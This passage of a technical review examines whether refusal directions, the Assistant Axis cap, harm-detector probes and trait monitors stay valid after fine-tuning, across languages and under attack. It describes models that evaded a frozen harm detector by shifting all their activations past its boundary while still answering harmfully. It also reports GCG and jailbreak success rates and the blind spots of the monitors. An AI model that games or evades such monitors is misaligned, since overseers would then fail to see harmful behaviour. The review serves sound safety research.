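Glass and colleagues infer that refusal now works in another way in these models and that the old direction probably no longer controls it. This is plausible, but measuring weights alone cannot establish it, because a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large. Suppose the original row is (10, 0) and the row after the edit and further training is (0, 0.1). The recovery is 0.01, but for an input of (1, 100) both rows produce an output of 10 along d. Refusal could in principle have returned along the old direction, driven by different inputs.

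Projecting d out of the fine-tuned models' activations would help to settle this. If the refusal rate fell to about 6% again, the direction would still control refusal, and only the weights feeding it would have changed. If refusals continued, the models would be refusing by another route, either through perpendicular directions or through later layers that respond differently. Glass and colleagues did not run this test.

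They repeated the experiment with an edit that shortened answers, and training undid less of it. The average length fell from 108 to 61 tokens after the edit and rose only to 69 after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to the training data, which contained refusals but few examples that directly encouraged long answers. The data cannot fully explain the difference, because SOLAR's answers returned to their original length while those of the three Llama models stayed short.

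Glass and colleagues edited the weights once and then left training free to work around the edit, whereas a cap continues to correct activations after training. A cap could therefore still catch a behaviour that returned along the old direction, but it would miss one that returned by another route. Fine-tuning cannot alter the cap's stored vector and threshold, so they would be intact even if the cap had stopped working. Only a new test of the model's behaviour can show whether the cap still works.

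### Harmful answers cross a fixed boundary

The third study gave training a direct reason to defeat a fixed direction. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models using a detector of harmful content as the only signal of what to avoid. The simplest detector computes a score from each activation:

z = ⟨w, h⟩ + b

Here w is a direction and b sets the position of the boundary. A score z above zero counts as harmful. Training minimised max(0, 1 + z), so it pushed scores down only until they reached −1. A second loss term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

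The main experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which had little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with refusal removed. In one set of runs, the researchers froze the detector at the start. Its penalty soon fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another set, they refitted the detector after every training step, and harmfulness fell much further.

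The frozen detector failed because activations for harmful and benign answers shifted in the same direction. Suppose harmful answers start with an average score of 2 and benign ones with −2. If training lowers both by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The gap is unchanged, so a new boundary at −4 would separate them, but the old boundary at 0 now classifies both as benign. The later layers can still distinguish the two kinds of content, so the model's behaviour need not change.

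This is why *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes the change as a translation of the concept and not a restructuring. In Assistant Axis terms, all personas shift together, which is a form of displacement, so the direction still works but the threshold is wrong.

The researchers also fitted new linear detectors to the models trained against a frozen detector. Given a random harmful answer and a random benign one, the new detectors ranked them correctly 88% of the time for Mistral and 90% for Llama, almost the same as in the original models. This shows that the two kinds of answer could still be told apart, but it doesn't rule out a rotation, since a new detector could work just as well along a new direction. A plot of the activations along the original w is stronger evidence for a translation, because it shows both groups moving across the boundary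 while staying apart.

In the runs with refitted detectors, the detector's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. If the underlying distinction had rotated as far, the change would be a reorganisation, and the old direction would be almost useless.

But a detector's direction can rotate more than the concept it detects, because many directions may separate the same two groups almost equally well, and a small change in the activations can alter which one fits best. Comparing two detectors fitted independently to the unchanged model would show how much of the rotation is ordinary variation. The rotation also occurred in different runs from the translation, and the training signal kept changing in those with the rotation, so it does not show that the concept rotated in the runs with a frozen detector.

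The models trained with refitted detectors also behave well without depending on the usual direction. When the researchers applied a standard method for deleting refusal directions, these models' harmfulness scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. The same method raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. The retrained models hardly ever refused outright even before this. Asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Others, especially those based on Mistral, often produced broken text, so incoherence accounts for part of the fall in harmfulness.

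The frozen detector's failure is a more direct warning about using the cap as a training penalty than about adding it after training. Such a penalty would have nearly the same form as the one in this study, and a model could satisfy it by raising the projections of all its personas equally, without becoming any more like the Assistant. Updating the axis and the threshold during training might prevent this, as refitting the detector did. Ordinary fine-tuning would not specifically train a model to evade a cap added afterwards, so the detector's failure does not imply that such a cap would fail in the same way.

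A comparison of persona activations before and after harmful fine-tuning showed that shared shifts can also arise without any such incentive. If a cap intervenes less often after fine-tuning, then, the model has not necessarily become more stable. A developer can assign the model a few roles and measure whether their projections still fall below the threshold.

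## Measuring the axis again in other languages and altered models

A developer who suspects a stored axis no longer fits the model can measure it again, but a different result does not always mean the model has changed. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris measured the Assistant Axis of one unaltered model, Qwen3-32B, in 31 languages and got 31 different directions.

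### One network, 31 axes

The new measurements followed the method of Lu and colleagues but used only 30 roles and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translated from English. The smaller set lost little accuracy, since its English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. The table compares axes at layer 32, the middle of the network.

| Axes compared | Cosine similarity | Angle |
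|---|---|---|
| English, measured twice | 0.969 | 14° |
| Swahili, measured twice | 0.886 | 28° |
| Spanish and English (the most similar) | 0.911 | 24° |
| Average of the 30 other languages with English | 0.743 | 42° |
| Chinese and English | 0.621 | 52° |
| Swahili and English (the least similar) | 0.378 | 68° |

Random noise makes two axes look less alike than they are, and repeat measurements show by how much. If the noise in each measurement is independent, then

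true cosine ≈ measured cosine / √(c₁ · c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the cosines between repeat measurements of each axis. For Swahili and English this gives 0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969), or about 0.41, which is an angle of 66 degrees. Noise therefore explains only about two of the 68 degrees. Repeating a measurement with the same prompts cannot reveal a bad translation, however, and no human checked the translations.

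Axes measured in languages that are rarer on the web resembled the English axis less. The average cosine with the English axis was 0.85 for languages with more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, and 0.58 for those with less than 0.1%. The rarer languages also had shorter axes, meaning the default state and the average role lay closer together. The same trends appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

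Yoo and colleagues also had less usable data in rarer languages, because the judge accepted 82% of role-play answers in the most common languages but only 38% in the rarest. When the researchers dropped this filter and averaged all the answers, the correlations hardly changed.

The axes still seem to represent roughly the same contrast. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each direction makes the model more likely to output, and in 30 of the 31 languages the best match was a noun such as "recommendations" or "policies".

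### What an English cap would do elsewhere

To see where a cap would intervene, the researchers projected each language's default state onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53, the layers Lu and colleagues cap in this model. Only the English default state was above the English threshold, so a cap calibrated in English would alter ordinary answers in all 30 other languages, even when the model had not drifted.

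That count exaggerates the contrast, because the cap also makes many small corrections to English answers, and a language just below the line would receive only slightly larger ones. The size of the shortfall matters more than the count. It was larger for rarer languages, so the cap would push hardest in the languages whose axes least resemble the English one.

At layer 32, a push of 10 units along the English axis moves an activation only 3.8 units along the Swahili axis and 9.3 units at right angles to it. The mismatch should be smaller at the capped layers, because the axes become more alike later in the network.

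Yoo and colleagues did not apply the cap itself in other languages, so its effect on behaviour there is unknown. It could even help, because earlier work found models less safe in rarer languages, and pushing them towards the English Assistant might make them more cautious.

The nearest evidence comes from steering in nine languages. In each language, the researchers sent the model 315 harmful requests with a translated jailbreak that told it to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Strong steering towards the Assistant cut this to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to 57.7%.

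Steering away from the Assistant along each language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English axis. Steering towards the Assistant, as a cap does, reduced harm slightly more with the language's own axis at every strength, but only one of those differences, 1.8 points, was statistically significant. On average, the English axis corrected behaviour almost as well as the local one, despite the large angles between them. The gap could be larger in Swahili than the average over nine languages, and these steering results do not show whether a cap would intervene at the right moments.

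Chinese breaks the pattern because it is common on the web, yet its axis has an average cosine of only 0.51 with those of the other 29 non-English languages, which average 0.79 with one another. Its axis is also the longest of all, and its default state is closer to the English Assistant than any other non-English language's is. Qwen's developer is Chinese and probably trained it on more Chinese text than the web figures suggest. Yoo and colleagues speculate that the Chinese Assistant has an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, such as declining to discuss sensitive political topics.

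Chinese was also the only one of the nine languages in which the unsteered model never clearly helped with a harmful request under the jailbreak, so a low cosine with a trusted axis does not prove bad behaviour.

### Testing a new axis

Giving each language its own axis and threshold is a reasonable fix when developers trust the model's weights. After fine-tuning, they also have to find out whether a new axis differs from the old one because of noise, changed answers or a changed network, and whether it controls behaviour better.

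Noise is the easiest to check. Measuring the axis twice in the original model and twice in the fine-tuned one gives the two repeat cosines in the formula above. The noise may be greater in a damaged model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave less stable answers when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. In a misaligned version of Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas also spanned fewer dimensions, most clearly in the final layers. This can mean that the roles have become harder to tell apart, so their average may be a poorer reference point than in the original model.

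The comparison should also run the same text through both models, so that a change in the style of the answers is not mistaken for a change in the network.

The angle should be measured early in fine-tuning and at several layers. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on logic problems and general dialogue for ten passes through the data, and repeatedly recomputed the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The direction kept turning throughout training, but it changed most early on, and much of the change was visible after one pass. It always changed strongly in the later layers, where Lu and colleagues recommend capping.

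Du and colleagues treat an absolute cosine close to 1 as evidence that the axis has changed little. A fully reversed axis would pass that test, with a cosine of −1, so a cap also needs the cosine to be positive.

Setting a new threshold requires new projections onto whichever axis the cap will use. Finally, researchers should steer the altered model with the old axis, the new axis and a random direction, all at the same strength. Of these tests, only this one shows whether an axis still affects behaviour. It is better to repeat the comparison at a few strengths, since an axis may work well for small corrections but produce incoherent text for large ones.

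### When the old direction works better

The newer direction is not always the better one. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared old and new refusal directions in a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. They edited the weights at one layer to strengthen whatever the model already wrote along a chosen direction r:

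W ← W + α · r rᵀW

Here W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and α sets the strength. They tested the edited models with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after an edit with the new direction and 4% after an edit with the original one. Against an attack that manipulates how the model samples words, the success rates were 18.4%, 16.4% and 10.8% respectively.

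Fine-tuning had weakened the signal along both directions by about a quarter, and nearly all of the loss came from earlier layers. The edit made up for the lost signal, which is close to what a cap does when it raises a low projection.

The new direction did worse largely because it was measured at a different token. An automatic search chose the token for each measurement. In the original model it chose the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, but in the fine-tuned model it chose the fifth from the end. At the last token, the edit responded much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones when it used the original direction, but only slightly more strongly when it used the new one. A new direction measured at the last token might therefore have done better. The comparison also covers only one model, which was fine-tuned on medical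 data that was not deliberately harmful.

A refined form of the original direction reduced the success rate of GCG attacks in all five fine-tuned models that Chhabra and colleagues tested. The rate fell from 36% to 0% in one version of Gemma 2 9B and from 66% to 1% in another. It fell only from 66% to 43% in the legal version of Llama 2 and from 62% to 47% in the financial version. The average rate of needless refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points.

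Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result. When they projected misaligned-persona directions out of a fine-tuned model, the direction from that model reduced misalignment and the older one did not. The two results may be compatible, because a direction must contain what training added in order to remove it, but a direction from before the damage may work better for restoring what training weakened. A cap restores a component, so it is closer to the case that Chhabra and colleagues studied.

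### A bad default as the reference

A deeper problem with re-measurement is that the axis, by definition, points from the average role to the default state, whatever that state is. If harmful fine-tuning has corrupted the model's usual character, a new axis points towards the corrupted character, and a cap on that axis helps to keep that character in place.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents an assistant's manner and the second harmfulness. The original default state is (4, 0) and the average role is (0, 0). Harmful fine-tuning moves the default state to (3, 3) and leaves the average role unchanged. The new axis then has the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the altered default state projects to 4.24 on it.

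Suppose the developer sets the new threshold at 4.24, the new average. A harmless answer at (4, 0) has a projection of only 2.83, so the cap moves it to (5, 1), which adds harmfulness. The old axis, with its threshold at 4, would leave that answer unchanged. It would move the altered default from (3, 3) to (4, 3), restoring the assistant's manner without reducing its harmfulness.

Most misaligned models are less corrupted than this. If only 20% of the default answers lie at (3, 3) and the rest at (4, 0), their average is (3.8, 0.6), and the new axis turns by only 9 degrees. Developers could reduce the problem further by removing harmful answers before averaging, much as the judge already removes failed role-play. The measurement would no longer be circular, because it would use an outside standard of good behaviour, but this works only if the judge can recognise the harm. The judge might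 miss subtly wrong medical advice, and the extraction questions might never prompt the bad behaviour.

Resetting the threshold on the old axis can introduce the same error. Suppose the default state falls from 4 to 1.5 along the old axis, while the average role falls from 0 to −1. Setting the threshold at the new default's average, 1.5, would leave the whole fall uncorrected. Lowering the threshold by only 1, to match the fall in the average role, puts it at 3, so the cap still corrects the default state's extra fall of 1.5. This assumes that the shift shared by all the roles is harmless, which is plausible because harmless fine-tuning can also cause a shared shift, but the assumption needs checking.

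A third option is to keep a copy of the earlier, trusted model and run both models on the same text. In the example, subtracting the altered default from the trusted one gives (4, 0) − (3, 3) = (1, −3). A cap along this direction, with its threshold at the trusted default's projection, moves the altered default back to (4, 0).

However, this difference contains everything the fine-tuning changed, including useful skills. If the training also raised a third coordinate that represents medical knowledge, the cap would lower it again. Researchers could try to isolate the harmful part by training another copy on good answers from the same field and subtracting its changes, as Vetter and colleagues did when comparing features.

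| Reference | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old axis | Harmful fine-tuning cannot corrupt it | May miss new kinds of harm or lose its effect on behaviour |
| New axis | Fits the altered network | May treat a bad default as normal |
| Difference from a trusted model | Points back to known good behaviour | Can undo useful learning, and requires a trusted copy |

As a trusted reference for training, Du and colleagues recorded the original model's projections onto the refusal direction for every token of the training answers. They then penalised the model during fine-tuning when its projections rose above or fell below those values. A moderate penalty reduced both the rotation of the refusal direction and the loss of safety without hurting task performance. A stronger penalty improved safety further but reduced the gains from fine-tuning.

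For the Assistant Axis, the old direction looks like the safer starting point, with the threshold adjusted for the shared shift and a steering test to confirm that the direction still works. Replacing it makes sense once separate behavioural tests show that the altered model's default character is still good. No published experiment has compared the three references in a capped model.

Other languages pose a milder version of the same problem. A cap built from the Swahili default would hold the model to its usual Swahili behaviour, which may already be less safe than its English behaviour. A cap built from the English default might improve safety but could also impose English habits of speech. Testing both caps in Swahili, on harmful and everyday requests, would show which effect is larger.

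### Watching several directions at once

A developer can also use stored directions to decide when an altered model needs closer testing. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each is measured once, before fine-tuning, by taking the difference between the average for prompts that encourage the trait and the average for prompts that oppose it.

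Every ten training steps, they run the model on 115 neutral prompts and calculate how far its average activation has moved along each direction d:

movement = ⟨h̄_now − h̄_start, d⟩ / ‖h̄_start‖

Here h̄ is the average activation at the end of the prompts. Dividing by its starting length makes different models comparable. A statistical model then uses the seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers, and an alarm goes off if the prediction exceeds 6%.

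Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a separate monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using LoRA runs on four datasets. They tested the monitors on three other datasets, using 468 checkpoints (saved versions of the models). By the same 6% standard, 217 were dangerous. The monitors missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

| Stored directions | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
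|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main direction of movement among the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality | 36.9% | not given here |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% | not given here |

The comparison with unrelated and random directions shows that the choice of traits matters, and the comparison with the single persona direction suggests why measuring along one direction is often not enough. Two Llama runs with different profiles across the seven traits had moved about equally far along the main direction, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

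Only one of the three test datasets was harmless, so Nghiem and colleagues added a stricter test. They fine-tuned each model on reckless answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on sensible answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning Llama on the sensible answers moved its activations 72% as far as fine-tuning it on the reckless ones, yet the monitors raised false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints across the four models. The monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints, including four of Qwen's eight.

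These results show that directions measured before fine-tuning can remain informative afterwards. They do not show that the directions still control behaviour, because the statistical model would work with any reliable correlation between movement along them and misalignment. The monitor, like the cap, covers only certain directions and layers, so it cannot detect a change that is perpendicular to all seven directions or that affects only later layers. The Assistant Axis was not among the seven, but adding it would create little overhead.

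The alarm rarely gives advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off at the same checkpoint as the misaligned behaviour in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Its main benefit is that it needs no generated answers and no judge once the developer has done the calibration runs.

A monitor calibrated on one training method or model can also miss dangerous checkpoints on another. Monitors calibrated on LoRA missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when applied to full fine-tuning without adjustment. Under full fine-tuning, activations stopped moving along the main direction within about 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the monitors underestimated misalignment. Lowering the alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed the test results to find that threshold. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous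 checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%.

The monitor failed most seriously on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. The original version never raised an alarm on them. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint at alarm levels from 5% to 15%. At 22%, it missed 21% of the checkpoints above that level and raised false alarms on 10% of the others. This is probably because the seven numbers measure movement since the start of the run, and a model that starts out misaligned may not move much further. Someone adapting a model from an unknown source would need a trusted earlier version to measure from, and may not have one.
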